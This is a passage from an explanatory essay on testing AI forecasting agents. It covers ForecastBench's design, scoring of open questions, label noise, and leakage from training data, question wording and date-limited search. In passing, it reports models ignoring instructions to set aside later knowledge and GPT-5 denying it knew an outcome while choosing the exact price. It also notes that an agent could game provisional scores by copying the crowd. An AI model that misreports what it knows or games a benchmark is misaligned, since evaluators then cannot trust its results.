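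The score on the full record is worse than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5. If the developer decides that two of the missed questions were badly worded and drops them, the agent appears to have some skill. It also appears well calibrated, because six of the remaining eight events, or 75%, happened. The two questions may have been badly worded, but nobody examined the wording of the six hits as closely.

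The June score can arise without any dishonesty, because a question about whether something will happen by a deadline can resolve Yes on any day before then, but can resolve No only once the deadline has passed. In the example, five of the events have happened by the end of June, and only those five questions have resolved. An agent that leans towards Yes therefore scores very well in the summer and poorly by the new year. An evaluator can avoid this by waiting until every deadline in a group of questions has passed before scoring the group.

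### How ForecastBench runs

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a live test, continuously and with almost no manual work. Every night, a program adds new questions to a question bank and removes those that have resolved (Karger, Chen and colleagues, *ForecastBench*, 2024). Half the questions in each round come from databases and half from forecasting platforms.

The program writes the database questions from templates. One template for ACLED's conflict data produces questions about whether a country will have more events of a given type, such as riots, in the 30 days before a given date than its 30-day average over the past year. A template for FRED, a US database of economic series, produces questions about whether a series will be higher on a later date than it is now. Others cover whether a share price will rise or whether a swimmer will still hold a world record according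 to Wikipedia. The program later takes the answer from the same source, so nobody has to interpret the news.

Templates also narrow what the test measures. Paleka and colleagues argue that much of ForecastBench measures performance on a few very specific time series, and Alur and colleagues question the relevance of items such as chess players' ratings. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the templates are public, so developers can prepare for them. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison, but readers can easily check the templates.

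The platform questions come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One asked whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. The program favours heavily traded questions, which tend to be of higher quality.

*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) describes the design as of October 2025, with a new round every two weeks and 250 questions of each kind. The program draws the questions ten days before the forecasts are due. According to *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds), entrants can download the questions at midnight UTC and must submit their forecasts by the end of that day. The institute publishes the forecasts a day later, when nearly all the questions are still open. Publication gives each forecast an outside time stamp and lets anyone recalculate the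 scores, as Dominus did with 423,396 forecasts on resolved platform questions.

### Two rankings and a bias towards short horizons

Forecasters submit one forecast for each platform question and up to eight for each database question. In the original design, those eight were for dates 7, 30, 90 and 180 days ahead and one, three, five and ten years ahead.

A new entrant first appears in a preliminary ranking, which covers only database questions. It joins this ranking once at least 225 of those questions have resolved, typically about ten days after its first submission, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. With the original resolution dates, only the seven-day forecasts can have come due by then.

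The main ranking, which adds the platform questions, admits an entrant after 50 days. By then, an entrant that took part in every round would have four sets of seven-day forecasts and two sets of 30-day forecasts to score on the database questions, but nothing longer. So at first, neither ranking is much evidence of how well an entrant forecasts three months ahead, let alone three years.

The institute chose 50 days because its analysis suggested that scores take about that long to become reliable, but the rankings still aren't settled by then. According to Dominus's account of the analysis, about 70% of the entrants in the top quarter on platform questions stay there after 50 days.

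The preliminary ranking can mislead when the margins are small. In March 2026 it placed four Google DeepMind models above the superforecasters' median forecast. By April, after more questions had resolved, only one remained above it, and Good Judgment calls the earlier result noise. The institute says its early rankings are robust. Both can be right, since several entrants with similar scores can fall below the superforecasters' median while the overall order stays roughly the same.

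### Scoring questions that are still open

ForecastBench scores a forecast on a database question when the date being forecast arrives. Some platform questions stay open for years, so it originally scored forecasts on open questions against the previous day's crowd forecast and replaced those scores when the questions resolved.

If an agent forecasts 0.7 and the crowd's current forecast is 0.9, the provisional score is (0.7 − 0.9)² = 0.04. If the crowd's probability is correct, the final score will be 0.09 nine times in ten and 0.49 otherwise, or 0.13 on average. The provisional score is lower by 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which is the uncertainty in the crowd's forecast. This difference is the same for every forecaster, so the provisional scores would rank forecasters correctly if the crowd were well calibrated.

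However, the method has a serious weakness. Paleka and colleagues warn that an agent can get a provisional score close to zero, meaning almost no penalty, by copying the latest crowd forecast. Until the question resolves, the method also penalizes an agent whose forecast is better than the crowd's for every point of disagreement.

Judging from Dominus's reconstruction, by August 2026 the main ranking appeared to count platform questions only after they had resolved. This removes the reward for agreeing with the crowd but leaves out the questions that take longest to resolve. Of the 90 platform questions the superforecasters answered in July 2024, only 57 had resolved two years later. The main ranking gives platform and database questions equal total weight, so each of those 57 counts about nine times as much as each of the superforecasters' 521 resolved database questions.

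When an entrant skipped a platform question in 2024, ForecastBench filled in the crowd's forecast. Karger and colleagues admitted that this might look generous, but they didn't want entrants to gain an advantage by copying prices from the websites. An entrant that was worse than the crowd could still have improved its score by skipping these questions. Dominus describes a stricter rule, under which entrants must answer at least 95% of the questions and each missing forecast counts as 0.5.

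### Planned changes and other live tests

In July 2026 the institute announced that it would add new superforecaster forecasts, updated database questions and quantile questions in the autumn. For a quantile question, forecasters give a value instead of the chance of Yes, such as the rate that GDP growth has a 90% chance of staying below. The institute doesn't seem to have announced the release of these additions by early December. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), published on 19 November after conversations with people at the institute, still cites the July results and mentions no new round, which suggests that the release may have been delayed.

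FutureX is a live test that gives agents new questions every day and asks for a point answer, such as a name or a number, without a probability. This format suits questions with many possible answers, but researchers can't use the answers to measure calibration. Cao and colleagues could calculate Brier scores on FutureX questions because their agents gave probabilities.

Alur and colleagues list Prophet Arena, ForecastBench and the Metaculus contests as the major live benchmarks. Prophet Arena takes its questions from prediction markets and collects forecasts as probabilities, so each forecast can be compared with a market price. But it covers only questions that traders want to bet on, and if a market settles a question incorrectly, the benchmark records the wrong outcome.

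### When the recorded outcome is wrong

Everything so far assumes that the outcome on record is correct. Researchers call the recorded outcome a label and errors in it label noise.

Some errors come from the wording of the resolution rule, as in the dispute over the word "permanent" in Polymarket's Iran peace contract. Paleka and colleagues note that Polymarket has repeatedly made mistaken or controversial rulings. A benchmark that uses such a question usually adopts the platform's ruling too. ForecastBench does this, so a forecaster who understood the events but expected a different ruling gets a bad score.

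Database questions avoid arguments over wording, but revisions to the data can change their outcomes after forecasters have received their scores. This can happen in the design that Karger and colleagues describe, where the program resolves a question to the latest available value. The GDP question avoids this problem because it resolves to the first estimate.

Other errors come from the resolver, the person or program that applies the rule. When a language model writes thousands of questions from news articles, no platform settles them, so developers often have another model search for the answers. Paleka and colleagues report error rates of 1 to 5% in one such dataset, whose resolver used the AI search service Perplexity.

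When the events being forecast are rare, a resolver with a 3% error rate can produce more false Yes labels than true ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 possible events happen, and the resolver mislabels 3% of the events that happen and 3% of those that don't. It correctly records about 19 of the 20 events but also records about 29 that never happened, so roughly 60% of its Yes labels are false.

The errors may also favour the forecaster. If a resolver misread the news the same way as the model in Levy's Israel–Iran example, it would mark that model's wrong forecast as correct.

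Developers can look for false labels without favoring the agent by checking a random sample by hand. If they check only the questions on which a good agent was confident and wrong, where a false label is a likely explanation, they correct the errors that hurt the agent's score and leave those that helped it. This inflates the score, much as dropping the agent's misses would.

### What 3% wrong labels do to a confident forecaster

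Take a forecaster who says 0.99 about events that really do happen 99% of the time. With 3% of the labels wrong in each direction, the recorded outcome is Yes with probability

0.99 × 0.97 + 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.9606

The table gives the expected scores for this forecaster and for another who forecasts 0.96 for the same events. Lower scores are better on both measures.

| Forecast | Brier, correct labels | Brier, 3% wrong | Logarithmic, correct labels | Logarithmic, 3% wrong |
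|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0387 | 0.056 | 0.191 |
| 0.96 | 0.0108 | 0.0378 | 0.073 | 0.166 |

The forecaster who says 0.99 is more accurate and scores better on both measures when the labels are correct, but the one who says 0.96 scores better on both when 3% of the labels are wrong. This happens because strictly proper scores reward honest forecasts of the label, which no longer always matches the event.

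Wrong labels do much more damage under the logarithmic score. A false No gives the first forecaster a penalty of 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.61 under the logarithmic score. The logarithmic penalty would be 6.91 if the forecast had been 0.999. When 3% of labels are wrong, the penalty for honesty (the gap between the two forecasters' scores) is 0.0009 under the Brier score and 0.025 under the logarithmic score.

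Paleka and colleagues work out the best defence for a dataset in which the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If a fraction η of the labels is wrong, a forecaster who wants the best logarithmic score should never go below t or above 1 − t, where

t = 2η / (1 + 2η)

With η = 0.03, t is about 0.057, so the forecasts should stay between 5.7% and 94.3%, close to the limits of 5% and 95% in Murphy's agent. The gain in this dataset is only about 0.002 on an average score of 0.53, because few of the questions are close to certain. Real questions are often much closer to certain. Dominus found that half of ForecastBench's platform questions had a price within 5 percentage points of 0 or 100%. For questions like these, the choice of score and the quality of the labels matter far more.

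### The wait for results

Live tests are slow to produce results, even when they run continuously, as ForecastBench does. OpenAI's GPT-5 entered ForecastBench in the round of 31 August 2025 and wasn't due to appear in the main ranking until 20 October. When Bastani and colleagues published their results that month, the leading model was GPT-4.5, released in February.

Contests with a fixed set of questions can take longer. Metaculus ran one from 7 January to 15 April 2026, and some of its questions resolved as late as May. The main analysis, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (BenWilson, 2026), appeared on 2 September, nearly eight months after the first forecasts. By the time such results appear, the developer may have rebuilt the scaffold around the model or replaced the model itself, as happened with all four models in LiveMacroEval.

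Questions about the next week resolve quickly, but results on them are weak evidence of how well an agent forecasts events a year away. Even a week is too long for developers who need to choose between two prompts the same day, so most day-to-day development relies on questions that have already resolved.

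## Backtests in which the model or the question gives the outcome away

Every backtest assumes that the forecaster knows only what was public before the forecast date. An economist who tried the GDP question this winter could not meet that condition, because they would already have read the August bulletin. FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs*, a forecasting company's account of its own methods, points out that investors backtest trading formulas but never human traders, who can't forget what happened. A language model can meet the condition if its training ended early enough.

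A backtest can fail because the agent's searches reveal the outcome. It can also fail before the agent searches, if the model learned the outcome in training or the question gives it away.

### Why stated training cutoffs are unreliable

Researchers usually try to keep a model from recalling outcomes by choosing questions that resolved after its stated training cutoff. Paleka and colleagues give an example of how this might fail. OpenAI's documentation gave the August 2024 version of GPT-4o a cutoff of October 2023, and the model denied having information about anything later. Asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it replied that there was no public record of a meeting. The researchers then changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question, to say that the model's cutoff was November 2023. The model then correctly answered that the two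 had met in San Francisco on 15 November. The meeting was not announced until 8 November, after the documented cutoff.

Paleka and colleagues themselves doubt that this proves leakage. In October, the press was already discussing a visit by Xi, and the model could have guessed that 15 November was the most likely date.

System prompts can also give a model facts from after its training cutoff. The one for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly stated that Donald Trump had taken office on 20 January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. A model backtested in the app on questions about the 2024 election would therefore have had the answer in its prompt.

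Some developers don't state a training cutoff for their models. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, asked Alibaba's Qwen3 models for their cutoff and got inconsistent answers, most often October 2023 or June 2024. Alibaba released the models in April 2025.

A model's knowledge can also end long before its stated cutoff. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on dated facts about the US economy, such as mortgage rates, with four options per question. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B has a stated cutoff of December 2023, but it did no better than guessing for periods after mid-2021. It may still correctly name the winner of a 2022 election, so this result doesn't show that 2022 is a safe year for backtesting it on political questions.

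### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

Many economists backtest models on years well within the training data and rely on a prompt that tells the model not to use what it learned about later events. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) checked whether models can follow such an instruction.

In one test, the prompt gave a model the US interest rate, GDP growth and inflation as published at some date between 2005 and 2025, and asked it to forecast one of them a year later. Apart from these figures, the model was to use no knowledge of anything later than three years before the forecast date. For a forecast dated 15 May 2005, that ruled out everything after 15 May 2002. A second version of the prompt kept the same figures and restriction but gave a false date, 15 February 2030.

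A model that followed the instruction would use only the three figures and its general knowledge of economics, so its forecasts should be about the same under both dates. Eliseev and Seleznev tested 80 forecast dates, one per quarter. For each date and indicator, they collected 100 forecasts under the real date and 100 under the fake one from each of three models, Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1. On all three indicators, every model's forecasts differed between the real and fake dates. If the date had made no difference, gaps that large would have had less than a 1% chance of appearing, even after a correction for the number of dates tested.

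The gaps were especially noticeable around the financial crisis and the pandemic. The figures for November 2008 were growth of 0.8%, inflation of 3.7% and an interest rate of 1%. Given the real date, the models mostly treated these figures as the start of a recession and made lower forecasts. Given the 2030 date, they treated rising inflation as the bigger risk. The figures for May 2021 were similar, with growth of 0.4%, inflation of 4.2% and an interest rate of zero, but the models forecast higher growth when given the real date, because they had learned that the economy was recovering from the pandemic.

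This shows that the models broke the rule, but not that they used knowledge of the outcome. The banking crisis was public knowledge by mid-November 2008, so a forecaster at the time could also have taken it into account. Eliseev and Seleznev ran a second test that allowed knowledge up to the forecast date, and the models failed that too. But a real date still prompts a model to use legitimate context that a date in 2030 does not, so the second test can't isolate hindsight either. The clearest evidence of hindsight is a single explanation in which Qwen3, forecasting inflation as of August 2008, cited the sharp fall in oil prices "in late 2008 and early 2009".

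The date itself might also affect the forecasts, for instance if the models treat 2030 as an unusual year. To check this, Eliseev and Seleznev tried other fake dates up to 2035. The forecasts usually differed much less from one fake date to another than between the real and fake dates, though Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the season.

Qian and colleagues measured hidden knowledge more directly, with multiple-choice questions on 2,226 facts about economic data, share prices and Federal Reserve decisions. They left out numerical questions that a model could answer by repeating the previous month's value. On the remaining 1,340, GPT-5 scored 76%, compared with about 27% for random guessing. In a separate round, each answer had to be marked as known or guessed. GPT-5 marked only 38% of the full set as known, but it correctly answered 61% of the questions it marked as guesses.

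Removing the questions whose answers a model reports knowing is therefore a poor way to clean a backtest, and telling the model to assume an earlier date is no better. When the prompt told GPT-5 to assume that it was the end of the previous month, the share of questions whose answers it reported knowing fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. Asked to predict Intel's closing price for January 2021, it responded that it did not know the outcome but picked the exact price, $55.51, from four options.

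The next table shows how this affects a backtest. It gives each model's accuracy when the prompt set a past date, for periods before and after its measured knowledge ended.

| Model | Before its knowledge ended | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 39% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 45% | 32% |

Some of the difference is legitimate, because in the earlier periods the models also had the preceding months' figures, as any forecaster at the time would have. But that can hardly explain most of GPT-5's 44-point drop, because repeating the previous month's value was the wrong answer to every numerical question counted.

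Training a model not to use information from after the forecast date works better than telling it not to in the prompt. *TEMPO* (2026) describes a training method that cut leakage from 2–13% of answers to 0.6–3.7%. With only an instruction in the prompt, models ranking shares sometimes quoted closing prices from after the forecast date. However, the leakage rate seems to depend on what a model writes in its explanation, and GPT-5's choice of the Intel price shows that a model can use a fact without mentioning it, so the rate may miss some leakage.

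### How much memory adds to a score

Even a faint memory of the outcome can improve a Brier score a great deal. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe a leaked forecast p as a mixture of the honest forecast h and the outcome o:

p = (1 − w)h + wo

Here w runs from 0, for no memory, to 1, for perfect recall. The error shrinks by a factor of 1 − w, so the Brier score shrinks by the square of that:

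(p − o)² = (1 − w)²(h − o)²

Suppose a model would forecast 0.4 on the GDP question without any memory of the outcome, but it has a vague memory of weak growth, so w is 0.5. Its forecast drops to 0.2 and its score falls from 0.16 to 0.04, which is three-quarters of the improvement it would get if w were 1. With w at 0.3, it would still get 51% of that improvement.

The formula also implies that leakage improves scores most on surprising events. If the forecast without leakage would have been 0.05 and the event didn't happen, the score would already have been 0.0025, and memory of the outcome could barely improve it. A model with some memory of the period will therefore look best on the events that other forecasters missed.

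#### Comparing scores before and after the cutoff

The standard check for leakage compares a model's scores on questions that resolved before its cutoff with its scores on later ones. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) applied this check to nine models on 470 Metaculus questions, using a prompt that told them to rely only on knowledge from before a set date. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) cites that paper's main result as a 52% gap between a model told to ignore its knowledge and one that lacks that knowledge.

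Zhang and Stadie found that a gap can appear even when models can't have memorized the outcomes. They scored five leading models only on ForecastBench questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, then split the questions into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half, relative to the crowd. Training data that ends in June is more informative about the politicians and disputes of July than about those of the following spring, which gives a model a legitimate advantage on earlier questions. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't distinguish this advantage from memory of the outcomes, however many questions a test includes. Some of the 52% could therefore come from this advantage too.

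Zhang and Stadie propose two ways to separate legitimate knowledge from memory of the outcomes. The first looks for a sudden jump in error at the training cutoff, which suggests that the model remembers earlier outcomes, because legitimate knowledge should fade gradually as events get further from the training data. The second runs another model that can't have seen any of the outcomes, and treats its change in performance over the same period as the part not due to memory. Both methods detected leakage that Zhang and Stadie had planted in test models. On leading commercial models, they found one sign of leakage at a cutoff. They found no significant leakage in five models that the standard check would have flagged, though the methods could have missed a small leak.

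#### Remembering without using

A model may also remember an outcome without using it in a forecast. According to *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs* (2025), Lopez-Lira and colleagues showed that models can perfectly recall some economic values from before their cutoff. Arunkumar and colleagues looked for a weaker kind of memory. They gave models only the name of a quarter, such as the third quarter of 2014, and asked whether US growth had been above 2%. They calculated how often a model rated a strong quarter above a weak one.

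Guessing should give 50% accuracy, but one model with a 2011 cutoff scored 64%, even though most of the outcomes it was tested on came after its training. General impressions of different eras probably helped it. Seven ordinary models scored between 66% and 83%, and six of them did significantly better than a reader that couldn't have known the outcomes.

Arunkumar and colleagues then had the models read Federal Reserve statements and fed their readings into a GDP nowcast. Using a model with hindsight instead of the one without it reduced the nowcast's error by at most 3.4%. But the test could reliably detect only reductions of about 9% or more, so it doesn't show whether hindsight helped.

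*Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) reports a sharper test of whether forecasts rely on the model's memory. The model, gpt-6-luna, could state the University of Michigan's consumer confidence index to within 2.2 points on average from economic data with the dates removed. Forecasts that relied on this memory should have repeated its mistakes, but the system's forecasts showed no sign of them. In the months with the largest moves, the system beat a forecast of no change by 1.63 points when the model couldn't recall the index and by only 0.17 points when it could. Reliance on memory would have produced a larger advantage in the months the model could recall. The result applies to undated inputs and is weak evidence about prompts that name the month.

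### Newer questions or older models

The safest remedy is to use only questions that resolved after the model's release. Developers rarely change a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, without giving it a new version name, so the release date is a firm limit on what the model can have learned. A system prompt can still add later facts. Paleka and colleagues suggest a more practical rule, which is to wait a few months after the model's stated training cutoff. The dates given by the two rules are getting closer because developers now release models sooner after their cutoffs.

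Both rules leave little to test on. FutureSearch says it can backtest current models on the last few months, but that going back a year would mean using an older and much weaker model. A period this short rules out long-range questions, and one event may dominate it, as the war with Iran dominated the spring of 2026. If developers start retraining their models continuously on the news, there will be no period left to test on.

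The company also worries that small updates might add later facts to a model without changing its version name, but says it has never seen this in its tests.

#### Models trained only on text up to a date

Another remedy is to train a model only on text from before a fixed date, which allows testing on decades of past events. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025), He, Lv and colleagues built two families of such models, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT. ChronoBERT predicted next-day share returns from news about as well as leading models trained without a date limit, and the researchers concluded that hindsight added little in that task. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents twelve models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Arunkumar and colleagues report that these models predicted returns better when their training covered the period being forecast, so the effect of hindsight depends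 on the model and the task.

Forecasting a ceasefire takes much more knowledge of the world than judging whether a headline is good news for a company, but date-limited models are small because each cutoff needs its own training run. Each DatedGPT model has 1.3 billion parameters (weights), and training it on about 100 billion pieces of text took roughly 2,000 hours of processor time. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), which adapts ChronoGPT to follow instructions, reports that the date limit makes the models weaker than current ones and presents them mainly as a way to measure hindsight.

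Qian and colleagues tested eleven date-limited models on their economic facts. All scored between 25% and 30%, about the same as guessing, on periods both before and after their cutoffs. These models don't know the future, but they also don't know most of what a forecaster at the time would have known. A good score from such a model would be convincing, but a poor one wouldn't show how a modern agent would have done.

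FutureSearch mentions a proposal by the AI researcher Owain Evans to train a model on text up to 2019 and ask it to predict events such as the pandemic. That model would have to be far larger than any in these studies to be informative about today's agents.

### When the question gives away its answer

A forecaster with no memory of the outcome can sometimes deduce it from the question's presence in the test. Paleka and colleagues call this logical leakage. Their example is a question from 2021 on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026. Anyone who includes the question in a backtest in 2025 must already know the answer, and before 2026 the only answer they could know was No. A forecaster who knows the test's date can therefore deduce the answer without knowing anything about the Queen's health.

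If a question is known to have resolved before its deadline, the answer is often Yes. The dataset of Halawi and colleagues contains questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including one on whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. Since that question resolved so early, a war must have begun. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in this dataset resolved early in this way. In another dataset, of questions that had resolved by August 2024, the share was at least 10%.

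These shares are small but can matter. If a forecaster that would normally score 0.18 on such questions uses the trick to score zero, its average on a dataset where 3.8% of questions allow the trick improves by about 0.007. That is nearly a quarter of the gap between Halawi and colleagues' system and the human crowd. There is no evidence that their system used the trick, and Paleka and colleagues say they can't show that fixing such flaws would worsen any published score.

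The remedy is to include a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. This excludes the question about the Queen in 2025 and the one about Sudan until 2036. It also leaves fewer questions, and the limits on memory have already made them scarce.

#### Questions written from later news

To get more questions, some researchers have a language model write them from news articles published after the forecast date. The articles then determine both the answers and which questions get asked. For example, newspapers report that schools in Nevada are closing this week but not that schools in Washington are staying open. Questions written from such reports therefore resolve Yes too often, and a forecaster can score better by favoring Yes even if it knows nothing about the subject.

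A question's wording can give away the outcome just as easily. One question, from a dataset by Dai and colleagues, asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked this beforehand without a reason to expect it. A sensible forecaster would put the chance near zero unless they knew the question was written after the event, in which case they would say Yes. Paleka and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of the dataset is overly specific in this way, though they call the judgment subjective.

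Companies and people that disappear from the news also disappear from questions written from that news, a problem known in finance as survivorship bias. If a company shuts down in early 2025, journalists soon stop writing about it. A forecaster in 2024 could reasonably have been asked about its revenue for the third quarter of 2025, and the correct answer would have been zero. A program that writes questions from the news of late 2025 is unlikely to produce that question. An agent that always assumes companies will survive would therefore do better in the backtest than in live forecasting.

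Paleka and colleagues tested how far such clues go by training DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on the earlier questions in the dataset by Dai and colleagues and testing it on later ones. The model had no news and had learned nothing about the period, but its accuracy on yes-or-no questions was over 80%, where guessing would give 50%. The paper's appendix instead reports up to 80% on questions with four options, where guessing would give 25%. Either figure is far too high for a model that can't know what was happening. On questions written by people, it scored 55% for Metaculus and 59% for Manifold. Some of that small advantage over guessing may be legitimate, since a model can learn from old questions that dramatic events rarely happen by their deadlines.

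Researchers have tried to balance these datasets by adding copies of questions, altered so that they resolve the other way. This corrects the excess of Yes answers, but the questions are still too specific. A more reliable remedy is to use questions written before the outcome and to keep all of them. Paleka and colleagues found fewer obvious problems of this kind in ForecastBench, which builds its question sets in advance.

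### Training on resolved questions

Developers can also train a model on resolved questions. In reinforcement learning, the model answers a question several times, a program scores the answers against the outcome, and training makes better-scoring answers more likely. Any clue to the outcome in the questions then does more harm than it would in a test, because training rewards the model for finding it.

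In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 Polymarket questions and 100,000 generated ones. The model received news headlines from before each forecast date, and its reward was the negative Brier score. It went through the questions in chronological order and saw each one only once, because repeated passes made it memorise the outcomes.

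The test used 1,265 questions, all with forecast dates after the last training question had resolved. To prevent logical leakage, the researchers kept only questions that were originally due to close before they assembled the dataset. They also used another model to find headlines that revealed later events, and dropped the affected questions.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
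| Market price | 0.151 | 0.043 |
| Trained model, seven runs combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| The same model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |

Training improved a small model's score and calibration. It then outperformed a much larger model but still did much worse than the market. Some of the improvement comes from combining seven runs. The best model trained only on the 10,000 real questions scored 0.199. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) later reported that similar training improved Qwen3-32B's Brier score by 27% and halved its calibration error.

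#### OpenForesight

Chandak and colleagues trained on questions with short written answers instead of Yes or No, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. Wrong reasoning gets a yes-or-no question right about half the time, and the training then rewards that reasoning, but wrong reasoning is much less likely to produce the right name.

The OpenForesight dataset began with about 248,000 news articles. One language model wrote up to three questions from each article, and another checked them and chose the best. Although the models had instructions not to reveal the answer, more than 40% of the selected questions contained it word for word in their text, background or resolution rule. Rewriting fixed about 90% of these, and a simple text search removed the rest. Further filters left about 52,000 questions.

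Training on 30,000 questions without this editing made the model worse at forecasting, probably because it learned to look for the answer in the text. Training on 30,000 edited questions improved its forecasting, and training on 10,000 that had passed every filter improved it more.

The final model has 8 billion parameters. On 302 questions from May to August 2025, it had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model fifteen times its size. The questions came from news outlets not used in training, and the model could read only articles published at least a month before each question resolved. Some of its advantage may come from practice with this style of question. It also improved on Metaculus questions, but a few larger models still did better.

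The crowd's forecast can also leak into training material. In a note added in October 2026 to a thesis on this kind of training, Levy reports that eight of 1,024 news summaries contained the market price at the time of the forecast or a number close to it. Levy calculates that this could have changed the gap between the trained models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was between 0.2 and 0.3 on a logarithmic score, by at most 0.039.

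#### Why time order does not solve the problem

Training on questions in random order is flawed because a model that has just learned who won a presidential election can easily answer a question about who will win the party's primary. Paleka and colleagues explain why ordering the questions by resolution date doesn't fix this.

Suppose two training questions both have a forecast date of 1 July 2026. The GDP question resolves on 13 August, and a question on whether the Bank of England will cut interest rates by the end of September resolves on 30 September. The model trains on the GDP question first and learns that growth was weak. It then forecasts the interest-rate decision as if it were 1 July, even though nobody knew about the weak growth until August. The question was meant to train the model to forecast three months ahead, but the model already has information from about seven weeks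 before the resolution date. Over thousands of questions, a model trained this way learns to forecast from the latest events and gets little practice at longer horizons.

Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between training in time order and in random order. They compared the two on questions from after the training period, so the result suggests the order matters little for forecasts of the near future, but it doesn't show that either order teaches a model to forecast a year ahead.

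Training on questions that are still open avoids the problem, because the outcome doesn't exist when the model makes its forecast. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that trains an agent this way. The agent searches the web itself and receives its reward only after the event has resolved, so training has the same delay that slows live tests.

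## Backtests in which search results give the outcome away

Search results can give away the outcome of a backtest question even if the model finished training before the forecast date. Researchers usually guard against this by limiting searches to pages dated before the forecast date. Later information can still get through, because a page may contain text newer than its date, or a page with only old text may rank near the top because of later events.

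### New text under an old date

Paleka and colleagues show a date-limited search that returned an article dated January 2024 with news of that October's Nobel Peace Prize. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, set out to measure how common such pages are. They describe four ways in which later information gets in:

- **Updates.** One question, opened in November 2021, asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The search returned a database of launches, first published in 2017, whose owners had kept adding entries through 2023.
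- **Links to newer articles.** For the same question, the search returned a harmless article from 2016. A box of related articles beside it reported a launch in December 2023.
- **Wrong dates.** A page that gave 2020 as the year of its last update stated that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A program that checks the page's own date would let it through.
- **Omissions.** A CNN timeline of conflict between the US and Iran from 1951 to 2025 mentions no war, which settles a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

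Pages of financial data leak later information because they are designed to stay up to date. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Yahoo Finance's page of past Apple share prices. The search index gives the page an old date, but its table always runs up to the present.

### Old text with a new ranking

Even when a search is limited to old pages, the search engine's current ranking can reveal later events. Paleka and colleagues searched for "October 7" and allowed only results from before 2022. Several of the top results were about conflict in the Middle East, although the date became associated with the Israel–Hamas war only in 2023. A search for "June 18" with the same limit returned ordinary pages about the date. Searches for "jan 6" or "wuhan" carry the same risk, because later events gave both terms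 new associations.

A leak through search rankings is harder to remove, because every page in the results can pass an accurate date check. Suppose that by 1 July 2026 half of the published commentary on the British economy had predicted a strong second quarter and half a weak one. After the ONS published its weak figure in August, readers and other websites might have linked mainly to the commentators who had been right. A search run in December would then rank those articles first, and an agent forecasting as of 1 July would see a false consensus that the quarter would be weak. El Lahib and colleagues looked for later information only in the text of pages, so their figures don't include this effect.

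### How often date-limited search leaks

El Lahib and colleagues searched for information on 393 resolved Metaculus questions as if on the day each one opened. A language model wrote 10 to 20 queries per question. With each search engine's own date limit switched on, the queries returned about 100 pages per question from Google and nearly as many from DuckDuckGo. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b then read each page alongside the question and its answer, and rated how much information from after that day the page revealed.

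| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with any later information | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one page giving a major clue | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page revealing the answer | 41% | 55% |

Older questions leaked more because the pages had more time to change. On Google, 46% of the pages for questions opened in 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for 2025.

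A typical agent reads far fewer than 100 pages, so it would run into fewer leaks than the last two rows show. The rating model's mistakes also add up over so many pages. If it wrongly marked just 0.2% of harmless pages as revealing the answer, about 18% of questions would have at least one such page. El Lahib and colleagues compared the model's ratings with human ones on 134 pages, and they matched on 76%. But the sample included at least 19 pages for every level of leakage, so the check is a poor measure of rare mistakes among thousands of harmless pages.

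They also tested how much the leaks improve forecasts. They gave gpt-oss-120b different selections of the pages from Google for 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, each with at least one page that revealed the answer.

| Pages given to the model | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.244 |
| Only pages with no later information | 0.242 |
| Pages with at least a weak clue | 0.128 |
| Pages with at least a major clue | 0.108 |
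| Only pages that revealed the answer | 0.129 |

When the model saw only the revealing pages, its median score was 0.014, so on at least half of the questions it was almost certain and right. A few large errors account for most of the average score.

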